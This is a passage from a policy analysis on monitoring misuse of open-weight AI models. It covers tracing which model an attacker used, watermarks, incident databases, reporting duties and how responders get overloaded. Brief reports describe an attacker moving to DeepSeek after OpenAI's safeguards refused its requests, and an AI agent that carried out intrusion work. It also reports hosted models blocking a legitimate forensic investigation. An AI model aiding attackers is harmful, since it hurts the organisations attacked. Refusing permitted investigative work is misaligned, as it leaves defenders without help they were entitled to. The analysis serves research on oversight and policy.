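To learn which model an attacker used, investigators have generally needed the attacker's own software, files or requests.

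| Case | Evidence | Model | Where the model ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG, July 2025 | The malicious software, which sent requests to Hugging Face | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | Hugging Face's service |
| Campaign by a Chinese-speaking attacker, May 2026 | Session logs and configuration files | DeepSeek | DeepSeek's own service |
| Attack tool under development, June 2026 | Requests to an exposed server | Four open-weight models and three hosted ones, all by name | Someone else's server |
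| Attacks by Chinese state-linked groups, reported in August 2026 | Scripts and logs | DeepSeek, in one case only "likely" | Not public |

Investigators saw the May 2026 campaign because the AI agent made a mistake. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that the attacker told the agent to start a file server, and the agent started it in the attacker's home directory. This exposed access keys, target lists and records of the agent's sessions to the internet. The attacker had been careful in other ways, emptying directories after use and turning off one tool's conversation logs. The agent's attacks on two kinds of software failed, but the attacker stole data from three organisations manually.

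TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. TeamT5 could not always identify the model the groups had used. It had recorded no incident involving the more powerful Kimi K3, and thought that model was too expensive for hackers to run.

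In the three cases where the model's location is public, the prompts went to a computer that the attacker did not control. None of the three is known to involve an attacker running a downloaded copy on private hardware, which is what most worries critics of open weights. Attackers may rarely do this because a remote service is cheaper and easier, or those who do may leave too little evidence for anyone to identify the model. The known cases fit both explanations, so their small number does not show how often people misuse downloaded models.

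Some attackers now build AI into malicious software. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported software in active use that changed its behaviour while running. Defenders can look for the connection when such software contacts a remote model, but software installed with its own small model would not need to make one.

### Published images and victims' reports

With sexual images, the victim or someone who knows them is often the first to notice. By then the offender has made the image and usually shared it. If the offender keeps it private, nobody may ever find out. Incident databases later record some of the discovered cases, mostly from press reports.

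Platforms can recognise known abusive images using perceptual hashes, short codes that stay much the same when someone resizes or slightly edits a picture. A newly generated image does not match any hash of a known image. US platforms must report child sexual abuse material to a national tip line once they become aware of it. Like Thailand's three-hour rule for dangerous diseases, this duty speeds up notification only after someone has noticed a case.

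Observers can seldom tell which model made such an image, because people who share these images rarely disclose how they made them. Their conversations can be more useful. For example, Cui and colleagues traced recommendations on 4chan, but a recommendation does not prove which tool made a particular image.

Sometimes a victim is the first to find the model, whose name or description may suggest that someone trained it on the victim's photographs. Mai and colleagues point out that the hosting site has no good way to check, because generating test images could create new abusive images of the victim. Researchers have partly reconstructed images of a person from an add-on file's weights alone, so a site might one day compare the file directly with a photograph, but no working procedure exists yet.

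The police can learn more from a seized computer, where images may be stored with the software that made them. Investigators get this evidence only after they have a suspect, and it can be incomplete. A disk may hold an image generator but no prompts or finished pictures. Tests of whether someone trained a model on a specific image work better on small add-ons than on large models, but they do not consistently reach the very low false positive rate a court would need.

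### Abuse of hosted models as a warning

Developers can see abuse of the models they host, which is a clue to what people are doing with downloaded ones. For example, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines evidence from Google's Gemini models with the company's investigations of break-ins.

The May 2026 campaign shows both the value of this signal and its limits. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules. Before Unit 42 shared its findings, OpenAI had also disabled an account it believed belonged to the campaign. But OpenAI could not see the attacker's work with DeepSeek. Unit 42 thinks Western companies' controls probably led the attacker to choose DeepSeek.

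If that happens often, the signal will weaken when it matters most. Suppose 100 people abuse hosted models and better safeguards drive 60 of them to open ones. Abuse on hosted models falls by 60 percent, although nobody has stopped. A government that used hosted abuse as its indicator would see an apparent improvement. It should check any fall against other evidence, such as the number of people publishing or requesting uncensored models.

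The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends this kind of combination. It also recommends monitoring altered models on public sites and creating a shared system for early warnings and incident response. The framework admits that these measures "do not close the visibility gap." That admission comes partly from a developer of open models, since one of the framework's two authors is Z.AI, which publishes the open GLM models. A shared system would also need someone to run it, and Mai and colleagues note that generative AI has no equivalent of a computer emergency response team.

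### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark is a signal in a model's output, often invisible, that identifies the model. If police find a watermarked image on a seized computer, the watermark can show which model produced the image and, with other evidence, help prove that the suspect made it rather than downloaded it. A developer could also search the web for watermarked images to learn how people use its model, but it would find only images that people had posted.

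If separate software adds the watermark to an open model's output, the offender can leave that software out. Developers can also train the watermark into the weights, but research is divided on whether it survives further training. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, says attacks are hard to trace to a particular open model partly because watermarks are easy to disable. Investigators who find a watermark therefore have useful evidence, but they can conclude almost nothing if they don't find one.

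A fingerprint is a compact description of a model that should stay recognisable after someone alters the model. It helps trace which models a model was derived from, and it could let a site recognise a banned model when someone uploads it again. Early methods proved unreliable and easy to evade. Newer ones compare the outputs and internal activity of two models, but nobody has tested their reliability at scale.

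Even a small error rate is a problem when there are many candidates. If a test wrongly matches 1 percent of unrelated models and investigators compare a suspect file with 1,000 of them, they should expect about ten false matches. Comparing internal activity also requires a copy of the suspect model, but after a network attack, investigators usually have only the effects of the attack.

An offender can combine a general image editor with an add-on trained on one person's face. Neither may be able to produce the abusive image alone, so there may be no single model to identify. Identifying the editor would implicate software that many people use lawfully, but the add-on is a file that the site could remove once it was identified.

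Watermarks and fingerprints can still make anonymous misuse harder, according to the Concordia and Z.AI framework. They work best against careless offenders and on sharing sites, where the whole file is available. They offer little against a skilled attacker with a private copy, the case where they are most needed.

### What a response needs to know

Hugging Face closed the weaknesses the intruder had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials before it knew which models were involved in the attack. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act gives platforms 48 hours to act on a valid request to remove an intimate image, whichever tool produced it. In both cases, someone who notices the harm can begin to protect the victim without knowing which model was involved.

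Knowing that an attacker used AI mainly changes how defenders prepare for the next attack. Hugging Face now makes sure that a serious alert reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week, which is a sensible precaution against AI agents that keep working through the weekend.

Responders need to know which model was used only when they want to act against the model itself. They might ask a sharing site to remove an altered version, ask a hosting company to stop running it, or advise its developer against publishing a successor. Governments also need this information to judge the marginal risk of open weights, because an attack that used a hosted model is poor evidence for restricting open ones.

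This is a problem for a monitor-and-respond strategy. In the example above, responders recognise harm after two incidents on average, but identify a model only after 50. Few governments would restrict a technology because of one case. If officials wait until investigators have identified an open model in five cases, 250 incidents will have occurred on average. With misuse doubling every four weeks, it takes about 22 weeks to reach 250 incidents, compared with less than two weeks to reach the second.

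Officials could shorten this delay by basing some measures on harm alone. For instance, a rise in fraud with cloned voices could trigger stricter checks at banks before anyone knew which model the fraudsters used. Restricting open weights on the same evidence would carry a real risk of error, since the fraudsters might all be using a hosted model.

### The privacy cost of watching more closely

Many people run models on their own machines to avoid sending their data to anyone else. When Hugging Face investigated an attack, it first gave the logs to hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own computers, partly to keep the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

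Requiring open models to report their users' prompts would undermine that advantage and do little to catch offenders, who could remove the reporting software as easily as they remove a filter. Most of the users still monitored would be law-abiding, such as hospitals and companies with confidential records.

Identity checks at the point of download are less intrusive but share part of this problem. Suppose a million people register to download a model and 100 of them intend to misuse it. A screening system that flags 90 percent of the offenders and 1 percent of everyone else would produce 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. Fewer than 1 percent of the people flagged would be offenders. Offenders could also still get a copy from someone who had already downloaded the model.

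Honeypots intrude much less on privacy because they record only people who connect to a server without permission, but they can still do harm. In Zenity Labs' observations, one operator accidentally disclosed a GitHub account name, and the researchers traced it to an anonymous user whom they considered the likely operator. Such details can be false or belong to someone else, so investigators should corroborate a name from a honeypot before accusing anyone.

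Searching public sharing sites intrudes even less, because the uploaders chose to publish the files. A government that wants to notice more misuse should start with these searches, honeypots, and simple ways for victims to report abuse before it asks every lawful user for identification. These measures would still miss a careful offender who runs a private copy and never shares the results. Finding that person would require access to private computers, which the police can seek when they have a suspect but could not justify for everyone who downloads a model.

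## What incident records show about deepfakes and self-driving cars

Misuse that someone notices may be recorded in a public database, which a government could watch for signs that a problem is growing. One of the best known is the AI Incident Database, to which volunteers submit news reports of harm involving AI. It held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. People already use it to draw conclusions about trends. In February 2026 its editor wrote in *AI Incident Roundup* that fraud using deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people) was "now a default business model" (Atherton, 2026). Four days later a Guardian headline said a "study" had found that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale.

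The study was a blog post. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites the episode as a reason to be careful with such declarations. The paper applies methods from disease surveillance to the database's records of self-driving cars and deepfakes. The methods can be tested on the cars because California keeps official records of their collisions. Deepfakes are much closer to the misuse of open models, but nobody keeps official records of them.

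### Why a count is not a rate

The number of incidents in a database depends on three things: how much people use a technology (E), how often each use causes harm (h), and what share of the harm gets recorded (q). So

recorded incidents = E × h × q

Suppose the use of voice-cloning software triples, each use becomes a third less likely to end in fraud, and newspapers start covering twice the share of fraud cases. Recorded incidents then rise by a factor of 3 × ⅔ × 2 = 4, although each use has become safer. To separate these effects, an analyst needs to divide the number of incidents by a measure of use, called an exposure denominator. For cars this can be the distance driven, but downloaded software has no obvious equivalent.

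The share of incidents recorded can also change for reasons unrelated to harm or press coverage. In the spring of 2026, Atherton searched Balkan news sources for incidents the database had missed and added deepfake advertisements from as far back as 2023. A similar search that summer produced a cluster of cases from Kosovo. Atherton warned readers not to use such clusters to measure how often harm occurs.

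### Six phases and three corrections

Health authorities often cannot count infections precisely, but they can still judge whether an epidemic is growing, stable or in decline. Abraham and colleagues propose the same for AI incidents, with six phases:

1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded an incident, which does not prove that none has happened.
2. Rare occurrence: incidents are sporadic and show no sustained growth.
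3. Rapid expansion and unmitigated: incidents grow faster than use, and no effective controls exist.
4. Endemic and unmitigated: incidents have settled at a persistently high rate.
5. Endemic and mitigated: incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
6. Rare and mitigated: controls work, and incidents are infrequent and mild.

A harm can also return to an earlier phase, for instance when a control stops working. The phase is meant to guide the response. Officials might only monitor a rare harm, but would start investigating one that was expanding.

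Abraham and colleagues correct the monthly counts in three ways before assigning a phase. They scale up recent months to allow for late reports, as epidemiologists do in nowcasting, and adjust for exposure. They then estimate how much of the remaining change is associated with public attention, which they measure for deepfakes by Google searches for the word, and remove that part. They did not make this last correction for cars because they judged that bursts of news coverage were short.

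The correction for attention is the least reliable. The model predicted 88 percent more deepfake incidents when searches were one standard deviation (a typical amount of monthly variation) above average, but an association this strong would appear by chance about 12 percent of the time. Incidents could also be driving searches, since a real wave of deepfakes makes people search for the word. Correcting for attention would then remove some of the harm the analyst is trying to measure.

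### Self-driving cars and California's collision reports

The database had 75 incidents involving self-driving cars between July 2014 and February 2025. The mean delay between an incident and its report was 170 days, but the delay curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted implies a median of about 17 days, so a few very late reports account for much of the mean.

Companies that test self-driving cars on California's roads must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year, or face penalties. Abraham and colleagues compared California's collision reports with the incident database over what they describe as 85 months, although the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, cover only 74. The database had at most four incidents in a month, while California had up to 22 collisions.

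The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. At that level, one series can account for only about 1.5 percent of the variation in the other. Shifting the database's counts by up to six months in either direction raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which was still not statistically significant, so late news coverage was not the main reason for the weak correlation.

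Abraham and colleagues then assigned a phase to every month twice, once from each source. The phases matched in 13 of the 85 months, or 15.3 percent. Some matches would occur even if the two sources had nothing to do with each other. If one source puts half of all months in some phase and the other puts a fifth of them there, they will agree on that phase in a tenth of months by luck. Adding up such matches over all the phases gives the agreement expected by chance, here 9.7 percent. A statistic called Cohen's kappa allows for this:

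κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it is (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097), or 0.062. Tempest-Walters (2026) points out in *Toward AI epidemiology* that kappa can be low even when two raters agree on most cases, if most cases fall into one category. That doesn't explain the low kappa here, because the sources disagreed in 72 of the 85 months.

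Much of the disagreement was unavoidable because the database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months. The method classified those months as "no evidenced occurrence", a phase that never applied to California, which had at least one reported collision every month. In the other 39 months, the phases matched 13 times, or one third of the time, compared with about eight matches expected by chance.

The sources also cover different things. The database's set includes accidents outside California, allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software, and a case in which the navigation app Waze directed drivers towards wildfires. Even a perfect news archive of such events would not match California's collision reports, so poor press coverage of accidents does not fully explain the low kappa.

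Cruise's suspension of its robotaxi fleet is better evidence that news-based records can mislead. The company stopped operating in October 2023 after one of its robotaxis struck a pedestrian and dragged the person along the road. California's records show Cruise's collisions falling from six to eight a month to almost none. In the database, however, the average level of incidents was higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, because press coverage had surged. The increase was not statistically significant, but an official with only the database would have seen no sign that suspending the fleet, the most effective measure possible, had reduced collisions.

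Mileage data do not establish that the rate of self-driving car incidents fell. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the cars drove 23.4 million miles and the database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. Abraham and colleagues suggest that more driving, rather than more dangerous driving, explains the number of incidents. The rate appeared to fall over those four years, but a trend of that size would appear by chance 27 percent of the time. The rate also divides incidents from several places by miles driven only in California.

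Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should assign phases using the data, rather than leave the decision to a formula alone. To show that this can work, they read the incident reports and picked out three turning points: Waymo's first reported accident in California in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. Their reading is sensible, but it is a weak test of the approach because they did not convene a panel, and the people who chose the dates had also analysed California's data. The turning points also reflect changes in the number of cars on the road rather than in how dangerous each car was.

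### Deepfakes since 2017

The database had 296 deepfake incidents between March 2017 and September 2025. Half of those since 2021 were reported within about a day, and 97.7 percent within four months, so Abraham and colleagues scaled up only the counts for the last four months to allow for incidents not yet reported.

They measured exposure by stars on GitHub, which users give to software projects they like or want to find again. They added up the stars of eight face-swapping or voice-cloning projects, halving each star's weight every 24 months because software goes out of date. A regression model then estimated how many incidents to expect each month from the stars, the Google searches and a general trend over time. The "risk" they tracked is the difference between the recorded and expected numbers of incidents.

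An algorithm divided this series into stretches with different average levels and found a break in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. Over the remaining 43 months of data, risk averaged 0.43 standard deviations above the mean of the full series, without spiking or returning to its earlier level. Abraham and colleagues call this an irreversible step into the endemic, unmitigated phase.

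If the break is real, corrected data can reveal a change a year before raw counts do, which would be valuable to anyone running a monitor-and-respond strategy. However, the date depends on the settings. When the researchers made the algorithm more sensitive, it found five stretches instead of three:

| Period | Recorded incidents per month | Risk, in standard deviations from the mean | Phase under the six-phase rules |
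|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 – June 2020 | 0.2 | −0.05 | No evidenced occurrence |
| July 2020 – September 2021 | 0.3 | −1.01 | No evidenced occurrence |
| October 2021 – December 2022 | 0.7 | −0.05 | Rare and mitigated |
| January 2023 – January 2025 | 6.7 | +0.69 | Endemic and unmitigated |
| February 2025 – September 2025 | 13.2 | +0.05 | Rare and mitigated |

In this version the high-risk period starts in January 2023, when the raw counts surged, so the year of warning disappears. In another check, the main break moved to February 2022 with half-lives of six and 12 months for the stars, and to September 2021 with a half-life of 24 months. Abraham and colleagues attribute the March 2022 break to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but in their appendix they describe Roop as the program behind an explosion of deepfakes in 2023.

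Even if the date is correct, it could not have served as a warning at the time, because the algorithm found the break in late 2025 using three years of later data. An official in 2022 would have had fewer than one recorded incident a month to work from.

The last row of the table shows how a poor denominator can mislead. More deepfake incidents were recorded per month in 2025 than ever before, yet the method classifies the harm as rare and mitigated because the stars and the expected number of incidents had also risen. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the denominator may have grown faster than the incidents. Starring a program takes almost no effort and shows interest, not use. People can star a program without ever running it, or make thousands of fakes with one they never starred. None of the eight projects is a general image or video generator, and the incidents were not limited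 to open software, so fakes made with hosted services count as incidents but add nothing to measured exposure.

The researchers also relied on their own judgement to label the whole period since March 2022. Under the six-phase rules, a level of +0.43 with a slight downward slope counts as endemic and *mitigated*. They call it "unmitigated" in the main text because they think nothing has been shown to reduce deepfakes. They may be right, but the label then reflects their prior judgement and cannot be cited as evidence for it.

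Press coverage could also make incidents appear to level off when they haven't. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which compares AI use with incidents for insurers, describes two opposite biases in the database. Public attention to AI brings in more reports, but as a harm becomes routine, each new case gets less coverage. A fake celebrity advertisement, for example, was news in 2019 but rarely is now. The paper suggests that falling coverage probably has a much stronger effect than public attention.

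The raw count of recorded deepfake incidents rose almost twentyfold between 2022 and 2025 and shows no sign of returning to its pre-2022 level. The study cannot establish how much of the rise comes from more harm and how much from more reporting.

### Fleets with an operator and software without one

Abraham and colleagues attribute the difference between the two technologies to who controls them. A few companies run self-driving cars in identifiable fleets under government permits, so a regulator knows which company to contact. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, Uber suspended its self-driving programme within days. In contrast, people had copied deepfake software thousands of times before any government took an interest, and no one can recall those copies.

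Cruise's collision reports support the first half of this, since its collisions stopped when the company stopped operating. The incident database doesn't support it. Abraham and colleagues tested 17 events in the history of self-driving cars, including fatal crashes, new regulations and suspensions, and none was followed by a statistically significant change in recorded incidents.

The researchers compared deepfake risk in the three months before and after each of 22 laws, platform rules and international agreements. Risk fell by 1.78 standard deviations after TikTok updated its policy in August 2020. It did not change significantly after the Bletchley Declaration, a statement from an international summit on AI safety in November 2023, or after the EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. The researchers infer that rules can work when applied to a platform that the fakes must pass through,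 but that broad frameworks do not reach anonymous users.

That is plausible, but these comparisons are very weak evidence for it. In 2020 the database recorded about 0.3 deepfake incidents a month, so a three-month window contained about one on average. One incident more or less could produce the apparent effect of TikTok's policy. Other platform rules did not have the same result. Risk was significantly higher after a group of early measures around January 2020, which included Facebook's ban on deepfakes, and did not change significantly after a group of labelling rules on YouTube, Meta's platforms and TikTok in 2024.

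The study was also a poor test of the broad frameworks. A declaration does not bind people who make deepfakes, and the AI Act's first prohibitions took effect only in February 2025, outside the window the study used for the Act's entry into force. More generally, a before-and-after comparison cannot separate a rule's effect from other changes in those months. Governments often act because a problem is getting worse, so even a useful rule can look as if it caused harm. Comparing platforms that adopted a rule with similar ones that did not would be more convincing.

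### Declining to classify

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, propose a more cautious scheme. Three of them also worked on the phase study. An analyst first writes a precise question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure in two successive periods, from official data if possible and otherwise from partial sources or expert judgement. The two trends determine the result:

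| | Harm per exposure falls | Harm per exposure rises |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falls | Receding | Concentrating |

If the estimates are too uncertain to give a direction, the answer is "unclassifiable".

For self-driving cars, they used crash reports that US federal law requires. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the distance driven rose faster, from an estimated 57 million miles to 187 million. The rate therefore fell from 9.4 crashes per million miles to 5.4, and they classify the harm as mitigating. Abraham and colleagues' rules, applied to news reports, had put the same technology in the rapid expansion category in February 2025. The 2025 mileage is extrapolated, partly from Waymo's announcements, but the rate would still have fallen if the cars had driven any more than about 108 million miles that year.

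Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme fails on deliberate misuse. For investment scams using deepfakes, the AI Incident Database had 21 matching entries for 2025. The total number of victims in these entries could be anywhere from 23 to 970,166, because one entry may concern a single person or a whole criminal network. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, and about 4,400 of those in 2025 mentioned AI. According to older surveys, only about 5 percent of fraud victims complain to an official body or consumer organisation. Exposure, the number of people fraudsters tried to deceive, is even harder to estimate because fraudsters do not disclose it. Mengesha and colleagues left both these scams and AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms unclassified.

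Leaving deepfakes unclassified is more honest than assigning them a phase with a start date, but it is less useful. If a government had promised to act once misuse was shown to be escalating, it would never have to act on a harm that nobody could classify.

Tempest-Walters proposes collecting data before any harm occurs. A language model would score the routine advice that AI systems give to professionals such as doctors and loan officers, checking it against the evidence and the institution's rules to reveal patterns of bad advice early. This requires a written policy and an accountable person who reviews the advice. Someone misusing a downloaded model has no such policy or reviewer and would not submit the conversations for scoring.

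### What mandatory reporting would add

California's rule for self-driving cars provides a fixed definition of what counts, a reporting deadline, and mileage, all of which news reports lack. Together they made the effect of Cruise's suspension visible. Abraham and colleagues want similar reporting duties for AI incidents in general, with deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe to 15 days for the mildest.

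*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) looked for rules on reporting serious AI incidents and found 27 provisions that require or recommend reporting, and 78 confirmed gaps. Most of the provisions name a body to report to but leave out what must be reported, by when, or both. Under such rules, a change in the number of reports is weak evidence of a change in the number of incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the scope of a reporting duty as unsettled.

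For open models, the harder question is who should report misuse. The EU's AI Act places its duties on companies that provide AI systems and, for high-risk uses, on those that deploy them. The developer of a downloaded model usually does not know about the misuse, and the person deploying it is the offender. A useful reporting duty would have to fall on those who see the harm, such as banks, schools, hospitals and the platforms where images appear.

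Other industries have rules worth copying. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that EU financial regulation pools related incidents with the same cause, and that international aviation rules require investigation of near misses without assigning blame. Pooling would matter for misuse made up of many small cases. If a thousand people each lost €200 to the same cloned voice, no single loss would look serious. Reports of near misses would supply part of the missing count of attempts. If a bank had to report the frauds it blocked as well as those that succeeded, its reports would show whether attempts were becoming more common or more successful.

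A legal duty to report incidents would not make the record complete. Aviation has some of the strictest reporting rules, yet *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites a finding that investigators had published a final report on only 57 percent of 269 commercial accidents between 2018 and 2023. It also describes interviews in which pilots in Greece said that fear of blame kept them from reporting incidents. A school that worries about its reputation has a similar reason to keep quiet about fake nude images of its pupils.

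Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys instead of incident reports for harms this common. If a survey asked a random sample of pupils each year whether anyone had made such an image of them, researchers could calculate a rate per pupil without knowing how many people had downloaded which model. The survey would miss pupils who never found out. It would show whether more pupils were being harmed, which a government needs to know to judge whether its response is keeping up, but not whether the software had become more dangerous.

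## What responders can still do, and when they are overloaded

If a survey shows that more pupils are finding fake nude images of themselves, someone still has to respond. Nobody can withdraw a published model, so responders focus on the sites that distribute it, the people who misuse it, the images and attacks they make with it, the weaknesses they exploit and the people they hurt.

| Response | What it reaches | How long it takes | How offenders get round it |
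|---|---|---|---|
| Delisting models and tools | Casual users who rely on public sites | Minutes to delete a file, but nearly five months for some re-uploaded copies | Other sites, private groups, copies they already have |
| Removing images | Copies on public platforms | Up to 48 hours after a valid request, under US law | Private messages, newly generated images |
| Repairing software | Every attack that uses the repaired flaw, with any model | 71 days to produce one fix in 2026; hours to never for owners to install it | Attacking unrepaired machines, finding another flaw |
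| Arrests and sanctions | People and companies that investigators have identified | Often months or years | Anonymity, living in a country that will not cooperate |
| Controls on materials | Misuse that needs something physical | Useful only if they exist beforehand | Suppliers outside the rules |
| Help for victims | Harm that has already happened | Can begin the same day | Victims who do not know about the harm cannot ask for help |

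Very little evidence shows how much each of these measures reduces misuse. For example, the before-and-after comparisons of deepfake rules were too noisy to show how much the rules reduced it.

### Delisting models and tools

Mai and colleagues cite criminology research suggesting that offending can fall when it takes more effort, which supports deleting models from public sites even though copies survive. A site may also achieve more by removing an original model than by removing each model built from it. But there is no settled way to pursue a model that moves between sites, or to let victims request its removal without reliving the abuse.

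Websites that digitally undress people in photographs are easier to act against than downloaded model files. Each site has an operator who needs a hosting company, a way to take payments and a way to attract customers, and losing any of these can close the site, whichever model it runs. According to a report that Mai and colleagues cite, these sites receive over 40 million unique visitors a month. Related services often lack safeguards. When researchers asked 155 face-swapping services to put a face on a nude image, 70 percent complied.

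Security researchers usually warn a software company privately about a weakness and give it time to fix the problem. That approach would backfire with these operators, because they profit from the abuse and could use the warning to hide.

A developer can also try to enforce its licence. *Beyond the Binary* gives the example of Meta, whose open models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. A developer can take legal action only against users it can identify and sue, which rules out most of the people governments worry about.

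### Removing intimate images within 48 hours

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires platforms to meet its 48-hour deadline and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies of the image. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces both duties. The Act also makes it a crime to distribute such images, but not to create or possess them.

Criminal law in England and Wales goes further by also making it an offence to create an intimate image of an adult without consent. The Online Safety Act requires services there to take reasonable steps to remove illegal images once they know about them.

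The American platforms' duty took effect only in May 2026, so its enforcement record is short. To judge how well the duty works, the public would need to know what share of valid requests platforms meet on time and how often removed images reappear.

Even perfect compliance with the 48-hour deadline would not shorten most of the delay if victims learn of the images late. Suppose 100 people a day see a fake image and the victim discovers it after ten days. By then 1,000 people have seen it, and at most 200 more will see it before the deadline. Instant removal at that point would prevent at most a sixth of the views. The deadline also applies to one image at a time, and an offender who still has the model can make another.

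It is less clear whether a victim could use laws about images to get the model itself removed. Guidance in both countries treats data that someone can convert into an image, such as a compressed file, as equivalent to the image. If courts treated a model's weights the same way, existing offences could apply to models directly. But unlike a compressed file, a model usually doesn't contain a particular picture. In one study that Mai and colleagues cite, researchers recovered only 109 near-copies from 350,000 of the most duplicated images in a model's training data.

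### Arrests, sanctions and materials

Legislators have started to target image generators. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence in England and Wales to create or supply image generators intended for making child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent. Because the offence depends on the maker's intent, it does not cover a general image model that is merely capable of producing such images. Texas and Tennessee take a similar approach to generators of child abuse images. Minnesota's law instead applies to what a service does, and forbids its owner to let users undress an identifiable person in images, unless the result depends on substantial skill by the user.

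Mai and colleagues found no prosecutions under the generator laws in England and Wales or the United States, so it is unknown how intent will be proved in court. An advertisement for a "nudifying" add-on would be strong evidence, much stronger than an unlabelled model on a seized laptop.

Guides to making such images are another possible target. Possessing a manual for making child sexual abuse material is a crime in England and Wales, but no equivalent offence covers guides to making intimate images of adults. US federal law covers neither.

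Arrests stop a known offender and may deter others, but they are of little use against state hackers such as the group that Ukraine linked to LAMEHUG. Sanctions can reach some of these hackers' companies and bank accounts, but like arrests, they require investigators to know who was responsible.

Suppliers can control access to materials by checking their customers, without knowing which model a customer has consulted. These controls work for misuse that requires a pathogen, a chemical or special equipment, but not for fake images or hacking, which require only a computer.

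Responders can also help victims when the offender is unknown. A bank can freeze a transfer, and a school can support a pupil. This help reduces the harm from each case but not the number of cases, and it takes more staff as cases increase.

### Why delays grow before a team is full

Every response in the table except controls on materials requires someone to handle cases one by one, at least at the start. A simple queue model shows what happens as the team handling them gets busier. Reports arrive at random, averaging λ a week, and one team can handle an average of μ a week, in order. Let W be the average time from a report's arrival to its completion.

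1. A new report finds λW others ahead of it on average, because λ arrive each week and each stays for W weeks.
2. The team needs an average of 1/μ weeks for each of those and for the new one, so W = (λW + 1)/μ.
3. Solving for W gives

W = 1/(μ − λ)

as long as λ is below μ. If the team can handle ten cases a week, the results are:

| Reports per week | Average time to completion | Average number waiting or in progress |
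|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 weeks | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 weeks | 4 |
| 9.5 | 2 weeks | 19 |
| 12 | Keeps rising | Grows by 2 a week |

An increase from 8 to 9.5 reports a week is only 19 percent, but it makes the average case take four times as long. When a team is close to its limit, a small addition to it also has a large effect. If 9.5 reports arrive each week, raising capacity from 10 to 11 reports a week cuts the average time per case from two weeks to less than five days.

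The model assumes that handling times vary widely and that a case already in progress still needs as much time, on average, as a new one. If every case took equally long, waits would be about half as long but would still rise steeply near the limit.

A team that has fallen behind also takes time to catch up after the surge ends. Ten weeks at 12 reports a week add about 20 cases to the backlog. If arrivals then fall to 8 a week, the team needs another ten weeks to clear those cases. If they fall only to 9.5, it needs 40 weeks.

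Growing misuse eventually overwhelms any team of fixed size. Suppose reports start at five a week and double every four weeks. A team that can handle ten a week reaches its limit after four weeks, and doubling the team delays this by only four more. To keep up for longer, responders have to slow the growth or find a measure that deals with many cases at once, as blocking Code-Red's content did.

When offenders teach others to misuse models, the delay also leads to more new cases, because they keep teaching while their own cases wait. An overloaded team then takes longer to respond and has more new cases and a longer queue.

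### Choosing among reports

An overloaded team must decide which reports to leave unhandled. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) simulated a supervisor of AI models in this position. It receives an average of 25 reports a month from ordinary users, 12 from organised public testing and five from experts. Each report has a cost, a potential damage and an "accessibility", meaning how easily someone could encounter or exploit the problem.

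The simulation runs for 15 months. The supervisor's monthly capacity is half the average monthly workload it measures in the first three. The researchers compared four policies: taking reports in order of arrival, choosing at random, taking the highest priority first, and balancing priority against variety in the types of risk. The priority score is the logarithm of 1 plus accessibility times damage, which keeps a few extreme cases from dominating.

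The results come from 100 runs of each policy. The last column shows damage divided by cost, a rough comparison of what each policy achieves with the same amount of work.

| Policy | Mean potential damage per report handled | Mean cost per report | Damage per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 181 | 8.6 | 21 |
| Random | 205 | 8.2 | 25 |
| Highest priority first | 559 | 11.2 | 50 |
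| Priority and variety | 458 | 9.7 | 47 |

Reports chosen by priority involved about three times as much potential damage as those taken in order. They also took more work to handle, so the gain for the same amount of work was about 2.4 times. Selecting for variety as well reduces that efficiency by only about 5 percent, which seems a small loss for keeping watch on more kinds of harm.

Part of this result follows from how the simulation was set up. The simulated supervisor knows each report's potential damage in advance, whereas a real one has to guess. The researchers also chose the distributions themselves and assumed that experts report much more damaging problems than ordinary users do.

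They then applied the method to 152,296 ChatGPT conversations that the dataset's compilers had marked as toxic. Working by priority again brought the highest-scoring cases forward, but the scores came from an automatic measure of offensive language, used as a proxy for damage. A polite request for help with a fraud would have scored low, so the result is weak evidence that the method would find the most harmful misuse.

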